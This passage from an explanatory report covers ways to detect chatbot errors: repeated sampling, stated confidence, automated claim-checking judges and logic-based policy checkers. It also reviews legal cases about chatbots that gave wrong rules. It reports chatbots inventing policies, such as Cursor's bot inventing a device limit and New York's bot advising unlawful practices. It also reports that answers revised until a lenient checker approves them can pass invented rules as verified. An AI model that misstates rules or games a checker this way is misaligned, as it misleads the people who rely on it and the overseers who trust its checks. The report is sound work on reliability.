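It also helped with penalties of 3 and 9. When the team told the model that only correct answers would count, abstaining could not improve its score, so they had it pick the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy then rose by one or two percentage points. This procedure differs from the one that lost points under ordinary marking, but the rule is stated so that the procedure can change to suit it. A system that is told how errors count can use its second answer either to decide whether to abstain or to pick a better answer.

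Comparing two answers catches fewer guesses than comparing ten. If a model picks among the four time limits in the tenant's example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two answers will agree by chance 30% of the time. If it picks one limit with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1, two answers will agree 82% of the time, while ten will all agree only 35% of the time.

### Asking the model how sure it is

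Instead of repeating the question, a user could ask the model how confident it is. Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were more often correct, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but every model consistently overstated its confidence. Answers given with 90% confidence were right much less than 90% of the time.

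An overconfident model's percentages could still be useful if they were usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the percentages separated correct from wrong answers only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering. For the smallest model, stated confidence averaged an AUC of 0.58 across all the tasks, while three methods that compare repeated answers averaged 0.68 to 0.69. The model generates its percentage as more text, which need not match the probabilities from which it generated the deadline.

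Asking "Is this true?" works somewhat better, at least for software that can read the probability of the reply. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the true-or-false method beat semantic entropy on question answering with all four models. OATML found the opposite with a more elaborate version, in which the model was first given several of its own alternative answers. That version reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve with the size of the model. The two results are hard to reconcile, and which method works better evidently depends on the models and questions.

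A tenant who types "Are you sure?" sees a "yes" or an apology, not a probability, and the model answers in a conversation that already contains "28 days". It may repeat its answer because the earlier text makes that likely, or drop a correct answer because post-training favoured agreeing with users. None of the experiments here tested that exact exchange. If the answer changes, the tenant learns that the model is unreliable on the point, but not which of the two limits is right. Asking the original question again in a new conversation is a cleaner test.

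Developers can also build self-questioning into the system. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own facts before it finalises an answer. This could catch an error that contradicts something the model has learned, but if the model never learned a rule, it has no better information when checking than it had when first answering. The same article calls semantic entropy readily usable as a safety gate in clinics, which seems too optimistic given the AUCs near 0.6 in later tests.

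### Follow-up questions about each detail

Long answers need a different approach, because two versions of the same advice may differ without contradicting each other. One may cover deadlines and the other evidence. OATML therefore breaks a long answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the software computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

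The team tested this method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the method detected the false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The sample is small, but the result favours having the model produce a detail again over asking it whether the detail is true.

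The follow-up question must not contain the detail being checked. If the model has said that form HB-7 is used to appeal against a transfer refusal, asking "Which form do I use to appeal against a transfer refusal?" could expose a guess, because the model is free to name a different form, such as HB-3. Asking "Where do I send form HB-7?" assumes that the form exists, so even consistent answers would not be evidence that it does.

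Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured a related effect within single answers. He compared the first invention in a run of false claims with the ones that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later inventions, though there were almost four times as many of them. He attributes this to the model continuing with little uncertainty once an invented detail is in the text. The models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but the finding is consistent with one invention leading to others. It is a good reason to ask each follow-up in a new conversation that doesn't include the first answer.

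### Errors that come back the same

OATML states that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, which happens often enough to matter. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* describes how three older models answered the same questions several times. Some wrong answers changed between attempts, while others stayed the same, mostly with a detailed and plausible explanation. Llama 2 was less accurate overall than the other models but comparatively consistent, so consistent answers do not necessarily show that a model knows the subject.

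Asking again doesn't catch errors the model has learned well, and a shared misconception is the simplest example. If many advice pages wrongly state that every housing appeal has a 28-day limit, the model will learn the mistake as firmly as it would a fact, and ten samples will all repeat it. The same happens with an outdated rule that the model learned well. Asking the model for its confidence or asking "Are you sure?" also fails, because the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

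A model can repeat an invented detail as consistently as a true one. If a model has never read about the board but still assigns a probability of 0.98 to "28", the chance that ten answers all give 28 days is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. High agreement shows that the model assigns a high probability to an answer, but not whether that probability comes from this board's rules or from those of other bodies.

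Web search can also make the answers agree. If ten attempts all find the board's old page, all ten will copy the old limit from it, so their agreement is evidence from only one source. In the closest test, by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.61 on answers from supplied documents. The tenant's case is harder, because most errors in that test are departures from the documents, and comparing answers can't reveal an error that they all copy from the same page.

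Asking a different chatbot helps detect inventions, since two models that guess separately will often guess differently. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, each from a different university. None of the answers had the right title or year. But different models learn from much the same web and search much the same pages, so they can also repeat the same error. In ISD's test of American voting rules, all six models repeated a Pennsylvania rule that a court had ended. A tenant who asked all six about a limit that the board had recently changed might well get the same outdated answer, "28 days", from each.

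## Checking each claim against a source automatically

Software that compares the chatbot's answer with the housing board's own page can catch an error that the model makes every time. The usual method has five steps, shown here for "appeal within 28 days of the date on the letter, on form HB-7":

1. Split the answer. A language model breaks it into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false by themselves. One of them is "the time limit is 28 days".
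2. Restore the context. The model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone, for example "this housing board allows 28 days to appeal against a transfer refusal".
3. Search. The software turns the claim into a query and collects the results.
4. Select passages. It keeps the few paragraphs that seem most relevant.
5. Judge. A language model, known as the judge, decides whether the passages support the claim.

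The judge doesn't need to have learned the board's rules beforehand, because it reads them during the check. But it can assess only the claims and passages that the earlier steps produce.

### What splitting can lose

Whole sentences are too big to check as single claims because they can mix supported facts with unsupported ones. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 separate facts, and that 40% of them were mixed in this way. It is less clear how far to split a sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes two claims, one for each state, but could be divided further until "California exists" is a claim of its own.

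Metropolitansky and Larson compared several methods for splitting answers into claims, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With VeriScore, 99% of the claims followed from the original text, but they covered only 56% of the checkable details. SAFE, a checker from 2024, covered 87%, and the researchers' own method, Claimify, covered 88%. A detail that the splitter drops is never checked, so the user gets no warning about it.

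Claimify also looks for ambiguous sentences. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It might leave out "You have 28 days from the decision", since the 28 days could start on the day the board decided or the day it wrote the letter. This avoids a false verdict, but the tenant would want to know about the ambiguity.

Missing context can reverse a verdict. Suppose John Smith argues for government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the splitter shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search then finds him opposing regulation of something else, the judge will mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson checked claims as the splitters wrote them and again with all the context added. The two verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search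 engine. In the tenant's case, the claim needs to include the board's name, because without it any other board's page could confirm the 28 days.

### From Wikipedia to full web pages

Min and colleagues gave each answer a simple score:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. The study used Wikipedia as the source and tested three systems on biographies of 183 people. Human checkers gave the ChatGPT of the time 58% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. Their checking cost about $4 per biography.

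To automate the checking, software fetched passages from Wikipedia and a language model judged each claim true or false. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in an average, so this "error rate" of under 2% does not mean that 98% of the verdicts were right. Random verdicts would be wrong on about half of the claims, yet they came within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method is imperfect on single claims, which matters for the tenant, who has only one deadline to check.

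FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same assumptions. They suit biographies better than official rules. An answer with five correct claims and a wrong deadline scores 83%, but a tenant who relies on it could still miss the chance to appeal. A board's website can also contradict itself if last year's page is still online.

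SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes five search queries in turn, reading the results of each before continuing, and then judges whether the claim is supported. Fan and colleagues criticise SAFE because its search service returns only snippets, the short extracts that appear under search results. If the time limit is in a table halfway down the board's page, the snippet may omit it, and SAFE may label a true claim unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

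For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues built a judge that reads the sources themselves. It searches up to five times, and after each search a language model decides whether it has enough evidence. The judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per search. The software cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. The judge then decides separately whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, it hands the claim to a model that can search the web by itself.

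Later systems try to do this more efficiently. FaStFact, described in *ElementCheck* (2026), skips some searches when a model is already confident about a claim. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to group claims, search for evidence and reuse what it finds. Skipping searches seems risky for deadlines, since a model may be confident about a wrong date.

### How often judges agree with people

Fan and colleagues tested their judge on ten answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and checking just over 120 claims. The table shows how often the judge's verdicts matched theirs.

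| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI's web-search judge and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

HalluHard's judge took about as long as OpenAI's and cost about a third as much.

HalluHard's judge leads SAFE on content by only about six claims. The percentages fit 87 and 81 matching verdicts out of 99, probably on the claims where the students agreed with each other, so the hardest claims may be missing. The 95% confidence intervals are about 80% to 93% for HalluHard's judge and about 73% to 88% for SAFE. Since both judged the same claims, a better test counts only those where one was right and the other wrong. If HalluHard's judge was right on ten of these and SAFE on four, chance alone would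 produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The real intervals are probably wider, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together and there were only ten answers.

Reading full pages should help, since a snippet may omit relevant text. Fan and colleagues attribute only half of their judge's wins over SAFE to this, and the rest to differences in strictness. SAFE misjudged 18 of the 99 claims, so at most nine of those show the benefit of reading full pages.

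For legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on citations and 86% of those on content. The reviewer was checking verdicts the judge had already given, which may have raised the agreement. Many of the judge's mistakes came from being too strict. On the research questions, for example, it failed a reference because the article ended on page 645, not 644.

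Other tests also find that judges wrongly reject answers more often than they wrongly accept them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's marking of answers about statutes with human marking. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. This judge had the official answer to compare with, but a checker looking for an unknown deadline does not have one.

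*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an audit of VeriScore's verdicts in which two people judged the claims using only the evidence supplied. Among the claims on which the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. So about a third of the warnings were wrong even on the evidence supplied. For the tenant, a false warning is less harmful than a false approval, because a false warning leads to an unnecessary phone call, while a false approval can lose them the appeal.

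Newer automated judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges matched one person's labels on 90% to 95% of 101 claims, while two people agreed on 88% of a separate set of 49. Agreement is much lower when the claims are debatable. The experts in *NewsBench* (2026) had to decide, for example, whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council lacks legitimacy. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim about a time limit is easier to settle if the judge has the right page.

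The choice of judge model also matters. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and listed the errors. He then gave five judge models the list and had them find those errors in the texts. GPT-4o mini scored 0.29 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93, where 1 means the judge found every error and raised no false alarms. Gemini's own biography of him contained four errors, so a model that invents details can still be good at checking against a reference. But this method can't detect inventions that aren't already on the list.

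### The tenant's six fields

A splitter would probably find three details to check in the tenant's answer: the length of the limit, the event that starts it and the form. The answer has no details for the other fields, so the software has nothing to look up for them. The table shows what can go wrong in each field even when a page seems to confirm the answer.

| Field | Claim in the answer | What the check could miss |
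|---|---|---|
| Authority | None | A tribunal hears appeals, and the board only handles complaints |
| Triggering event | The date on the letter | The page has "from the decision", and the judge takes this to mean the letter |
| Length | 28 days | The 28 days are the board's own deadline for replying |
| Way of counting days | None | A separate page explains that only working days count |
| Form or channel | Form HB-7 | The form exists, but it is for requesting a transfer |
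| Exceptions and date in force | None | The page covers only letters sent before 1 January |

Suppose the letter is dated 1 March and the board's page contains the words "within 28 days". The judge marks "the time limit is 28 days" as supported, and the tenant plans to appeal by 29 March. The page could contain those words and the deadline could still be different. If the period really starts with the board's decision, made a week before the date on the letter, it ends on 22 March. If the page is out of date and the limit is now 14 days from the date on the letter, it ends on 15 March. If only working days count, it ends after 29 March.

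An outdated page is especially hard to catch because it can end the search. HalluHard's judge stops searching once it has enough evidence, and last year's page can look sufficient. To find the new limit, the judge would have to keep searching for evidence against a claim it has already confirmed. A checker for procedural rules could instead start with the six fields and search for an answer to each, including when the rule took effect. It would then report a blank where the page has no instructions for counting the days.

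Judges can also be too strict about numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often marked claims false because they contained rounded figures, until the researchers told it to allow minor rounding. Such a judge might reject "about a month" when the rule is 28 days, even if the vague wording accurately reflects the answering model's uncertainty. But a judge that allows rounding might also accept "30 days", and a tenant who relied on that figure could miss the deadline by two days.

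### When the search finds nothing

An "unsupported" verdict can mean that a source contradicts the claim or only that no passage mentions it. FActScore puts both in one category. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead labels claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The judge instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also distinguish details missing from the reference answer from details that contradict it.

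Checkers sometimes fail to find a source for a true claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that human checkers had marked as unsupported and found that three were marked wrongly, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page. For example, Zamfir Arbore did work for *Românul*, but only the page about *Românul* mentions it. HalluHard's judge rejected a correct citation of an American appeals court decision because it found the decision online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers.

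A missing citation is also poor evidence that a claim was invented, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) found in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They ran automatic hallucination measures on answers to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. On the medical questions, a physician's answers scored worse overall than those of GPT-3.5, an old model, mainly because the measures found more factual claims in his answers. He also cited no sources, since doctors don't give patients references, and when the researchers pressed him for one, he replied "med school".

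If the search finds nothing about the tenant's deadline, the rule may still be in a leaflet that the software can't open, or only in the refusal letter. A missing detail is more likely to be invented if the source ought to include it. If the software finds the board's complete, current list of forms and HB-7 isn't on it, the form very probably doesn't exist.

Having people settle every unclear case would be expensive. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, which has labels for 1,913 claims.

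### Answers that must rest on supplied documents

A housing board that runs its own chatbot can give it the current rules and require it to base every answer on them. The model that judges the answers then only has to decide whether those documents support them, so it doesn't need to search the web for the right page. It can still misread the documents. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries of supplied documents. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection, and the weakest disagreed on up to 29%.

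Answers about policies are harder to check than summaries because a missing condition can make an otherwise correct answer wrong. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, tested several checkers on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. About two-thirds of the answers were valid, and the researchers made most of the others by altering valid ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each test three times. Most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, which sells the checker in the last row.

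| Checker | Valid answers it approved | Faulty answers it approved | Share of its approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer at once | 88% | 49% | 22% |
| MiniCheck | 84% | 35% | 17% |
| RefChecker | 76% | 25% | 14% |
| FACTS Grounding, part by part | 71% | 15% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55% | 9% | 7% |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 15% | 2% | 6% |

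The two FACTS Grounding rows are a good reason to judge an answer part by part. Doing so reduced the share of faulty answers that were approved from 49% to 15%, though fewer valid answers were approved too.

### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate the policy into formal logic, as Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described in an earlier version of the same paper. The policy might be the board's rule that tenants must appeal within 28 days of receiving the letter, unless they were ill.

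1. A language model reads the policy and defines variables, such as the number of days since the letter arrived, whether the tenant was ill and whether the appeal is in time.
2. It writes the rules in terms of these variables. One would be "if more than 28 days have passed and the tenant was not ill, the appeal is not in time". An expert at the board can correct the variables and rules.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into the same variables. By default, the system goes on only if all three translations agree in meaning.
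4. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical rules, tests the answer against the policy.

If the chatbot tells a tenant "your letter arrived 30 days ago, so you are too late", the solver finds that this doesn't follow. It returns a case where the answer could be false, in which the tenant was ill. The chatbot can then ask whether the tenant was ill or add the exception to its answer.

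The solver is also good at calculations that mislead readers. An and colleagues give the example of a pensioner with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this isn't enough, but under the park's rules for discounts, fees, credits and tax, the visitor can buy $15 of credit for $9 and get in for a total of about $35.34. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, while the solver found the combination that works.

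An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4%, which means that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all the system's decisions. This figure overstates how reliable the approvals are, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The system approved 179 answers in 1,689 decisions, and ten of those approvals (5.6%) were wrong. If half of the answers had been faulty instead of a third, about 11% of its approvals would have been wrong. It also failed to approve 85% of the valid answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a chatbot can revise an answer that fails or pass the question to a person.

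A chatbot that revises an answer until a lenient checker approves it can end up with an invented rule that looks verified. The test included 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, three checkers had approved answers to all 14, a fourth had approved answers to nine, and the logic checker had approved an answer to one.

The logic method is weakest at the translation step, because the solver proves things only about the translated policy. An and colleagues list tables, cross-references, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits among the features that cause trouble, and official rules contain many of them. For example, a refund policy from the airline Ryanair had a broad rule denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later section listing exceptions. The first translation didn't encode these as exceptions,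 so the rules contradicted each other when a passenger had been denied boarding.

People spent several hours correcting the Ryanair translation. Approvals of valid answers then rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and approvals of faulty answers fell from two to none out of 18. With so few faulty answers in the test, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The people correcting the translation had also used some of the test questions while they worked.

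A translation error could easily affect the tenant's deadline. The software builds one set of rules from a long document by merging variables with similar descriptions, and "days since the date on the letter" is very similar to "days since the letter arrived." If the software merges these two, an answer that counts from the wrong day can pass as valid, and the outputs of all three language models can match because they use the same faulty variable.

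## How people and organisations can check before acting

The tenant can usually find the board's appeals page in a few minutes, even though they can't run a logic solver on the chatbot's answer. The page helps only if the tenant checks the right details of the answer against it. The five steps below are common-sense responses to errors found in tests and real cases, and have no measured success rate.

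1. Mark every date, number, form, "must" and "may" in the answer. The tenant will act on these details, and the model could have written any of them without having learned the rule.
2. Find the body that administers the rule, starting from the refusal letter rather than the chatbot. If the model has named the wrong body, the tenant will check everything else against the wrong rules.
3. Open that body's current page. A search engine's AI summary or a second chatbot may have taken the limit from the same outdated page as the first.
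4. Match the place, the date in force and the triggering event. Finding "28 days" on a page confirms little if the page is for the next county, covers only last year's letters or gives the board's own time for replying.
5. If no page gives the rule, treat it as unknown and ask the office. The model may still be right, but the tenant has no good reason to rely on it.

People checking a deadline with an office should ask for the date without suggesting one, because the office may not correct a wrong date. In *Mr W Murray v Network Rail Infrastructure Ltd*, a British employment case that doesn't mention a chatbot, the claimant counted three months from the date of a certificate from ACAS, the conciliation service. He gave the resulting deadline, 23 March, in an email, and the recipient didn't correct him. The tribunal found that he had not checked his assumption, and that an internet search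 would have shown it was wrong. The tenant should therefore ask "What is the last day on which you will accept my appeal?" without mentioning 28 days, and request a written reply.

Few people will do all this for every detail, so they should start where a mistake would cost most. A check is worth making if

chance that the detail is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of checking

A ten-minute phone call easily passes this test for an appeal deadline. The table suggests an order for the tenant.

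| Order | Detail | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last day for appealing | The right to appeal |
| 2 | Body and address | The right to appeal, if nobody receives it in time |
| 3 | Form | A delay while the tenant sends the right one, or the appeal if no time is left |
| 4 | Supporting documents | Usually a request for more |

Appealing early leaves time to correct most of these mistakes. A tenant who appeals in the first week and asks the board to confirm receipt can still fix a wrong form, or a wrong address like the one Inland Fireworks used a day before its deadline.

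### Air Canada, Cursor and New York City

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by completing the Ticket Refund Application form within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with a different rule, under which the airline did not consider requests made after travel.

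Moffatt bought two tickets for about $1,640 in total, applied within days and spent months asking for a partial refund. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Exact figures from an official body can be wrong too. Two slips in the tribunal's addition left Moffatt $20 short.)

Opening the linked page would have revealed the error. With about $650 at stake, even a 5% chance of an error made that minute of reading worth more than $30. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how big the discount was. Asking on that call whether passengers could claim it after flying might have revealed the error too. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the 90 days may have been invented by a language model or may have come from an old script.

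The invention is clearer in the case of Cursor, an AI coding assistant. In April 2025 users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", a bot, saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to a deleted Reddit post quoted by eWeek. No such policy existed. Goldman (2025) recounts in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users reported cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised on Reddit and said that the company was investigating a bug.

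This user had in effect skipped to the fifth step and asked the office, but the office's reply was itself made up. The third step would have raised doubts, because a real one-device limit should appear in a paid subscription's terms. Replying "Where is this policy published?" would have been a sensible test, as long as the user then opened the page.

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023. When the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot*, that the city was keeping the chatbot online anyway.

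These answers were permissions, so a reader who marked only numbers and the word "must" for checking would have missed them. Anyone who read the city's rules on tips or cash would have found the errors. But the chatbot was on the city's website, so a shopkeeper could easily have thought that asking it was the same as checking with the city.

The chatbot was still running when Zohran Mamdani succeeded the mayor who introduced it. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website.

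### Do links and warnings make people check?

Few people in the experiments on trust opened the links, but they had little to lose by not checking. Moffatt stood to lose several hundred dollars and still relied on the chatbot, although the airline's actual rule was one click away.

After the first reports that New York's chatbot gave wrong answers, its page displayed a more prominent notice telling users to "always double-check" its information through the links and not to treat it as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). Visitors later had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

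It is hard to tell whether this made anyone check. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) counts users' ratings of answers, not how often they opened the links. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The city's technology office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all responses, which gives about 2% but treats everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied. Even a user's satisfaction would be weak evidence that the answer was correct, because a shopkeeper who believes a wrong rule has no reason to complain about it.

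Branden Deysel, an Australian worker, received a more pointed warning when he asked ChatGPT about his former employer. The chatbot suggested several legal actions but advised him to consult a lawyer or union representative first. He started proceedings without doing so.

Cases like these can't show how often warnings fail, because people who heed a warning rarely end up before a tribunal. Neither a general notice nor a hedge on every answer shows a tenant which detail to check. If an answer gives a 28-day time limit, a note right beside it, such as "We could not find this time limit on the board's website", would probably help more than a notice at the top of the page.

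### Who is responsible for what a chatbot tells people

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Checking the link would have been prudent, but Moffatt, the customer, had no duty to do it.

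A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, had sued the company behind a cosmetic clinic whose two directors call themselves Dr Rick and Dr Nick. On 3 April 2025 the clinic's chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications and gave them a different specialist title each time. Neither doctor had any of these titles, and two of the three don't exist in Germany. A user could have discovered that the titles were invented by asking again or by checking the doctors' profiles on the same website, which were correct.

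The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the clinic's arguments that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the public knows such programs make mistakes and checks their output. It found that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its statements, since it had easily fixed them after the complaint. The court also knew of no general experience showing that consumers distrust chatbots, and thought that many trust a machine more than a person. It added that the clinic would probably not have installed a chatbot that its customers didn't believe. These were the judges' own views of the public, not survey findings. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

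Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court did not treat Google as an ordinary search engine, which lists other people's pages, because the overview made new claims that none of its cited pages contained. The fact that users could check the links did not excuse Google, since the overview read as a complete answer and had no visible warning that it might be unreliable. The ruling was an interim injunction, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google planned to appeal.

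By contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled in favour of a chatbot's provider in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the chatbot's promise did not bind its provider and that a wrong answer alone did not make the provider liable. The user had to show fault, and clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards help a provider defend itself.

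The difference comes partly from national law and partly from the facts. Air Canada and the clinic knew their own policies and staff, and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. The Chinese provider ran a general chatbot that made a mistake about another organisation's campus. The tenant's position would probably be stronger if the "28 days" came from the board's own chatbot than from ChatGPT.

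American law is less settled. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case similar to the Canadian and Hamm cases as of June. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. In July a court refused to throw out an activist's defamation suit against Google over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling doesn't decide who is right.

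Only Moffatt won compensation for relying on a wrong rule. The Hamm and Munich courts ordered companies to stop making false statements. Those orders protect future customers and the publisher's reputation, but they don't compensate a misled reader. None of these rulings restored a missed legal deadline.

### Late applications and reliance on a model

Tribunals have shown little sympathy for people who blame a chatbot. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), Deysel needed more time to apply to Australia's Fair Work Commission. The limit was 21 days from dismissal, and the commission put his delay at 919 days. His main explanation was that he had not known his rights. The commission replied that not knowing about a time limit is no reason for missing it.

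The law allows extra time only in exceptional circumstances. Deputy President Slevin found that Deysel's reliance on ChatGPT was part of such circumstances, but that those circumstances "tell against granting an extension of time" (quoted in HRD's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim*). He could see no basis for ChatGPT's advice and called the proceedings "hopeless".

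This case supports only limited conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence Folly Called Out By Fair Work Commission* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that Deysel's application would have failed even without ChatGPT, because it was late and he had resigned. ChatGPT also didn't give him a wrong deadline. A tenant who missed a limit by two days because of an invented "28 days" would have a better case, but the refusal to give Inland Fireworks more time shows that even a slightly late application can fail. In another case, the Fair Work Commission treated an application as late because it arrived four seconds after midnight on the 22nd day.

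The first step of the routine, which makes the user look at every date, also catches dates that the software has left blank. According to the tax information service Ross Martin, a Mr Rafique missed a British tax tribunal's deadline for sending documents, and the tribunal automatically struck out his appeal. He then applied to have it reinstated, using an AI-generated application that still contained a note to insert a date "within 28 days of letter". The software had left the date open, which is better than inventing one, but he sent the application without filling it in.

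Invented case citations are a separate problem, and the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) treats them partly as a supervision problem.

### What operators can do

The company or public body that runs a chatbot can prevent many of these errors more easily than its users can catch them. Supplying the right documents helps but is not enough. Aesthetify's chatbot made false claims about the directors' titles, although the company maintained that it drew only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, which both sides agreed contained no such claims.

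Organisations can show the policy's exact words beside the model's answer. Ordinary software should copy them from the document, because a model that retypes a rule can change it. If Air Canada's chatbot had displayed the sentence about requests made after travel, Moffatt would have seen the contradiction without clicking on anything. The tenant would still have to check which letters the rule covers and when it took effect.

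Dates are safer in a table that staff maintain. For the housing board, two of its rows might look like this:

| Decision | Letters dated | Time limit | Counted from | Days counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer refusal | Before 1 January | 28 days | Date on the letter | Calendar days |
| Transfer refusal | 1 January or later | 14 days | Date on the letter | Calendar days |

The model identifies which decision the tenant means and prompts the tenant for the date on the letter. Ordinary code then finds the matching row in the table of deadlines, adds the number of days to that date and puts the result into a fixed sentence. For a letter dated 1 March, the code gives 15 March, so the model never writes the date. The model can still identify the wrong decision, so the answer should name the decision and the letter date it used. Staff also have to update the table when the rule changes, or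 the chatbot will keep giving the old deadline.

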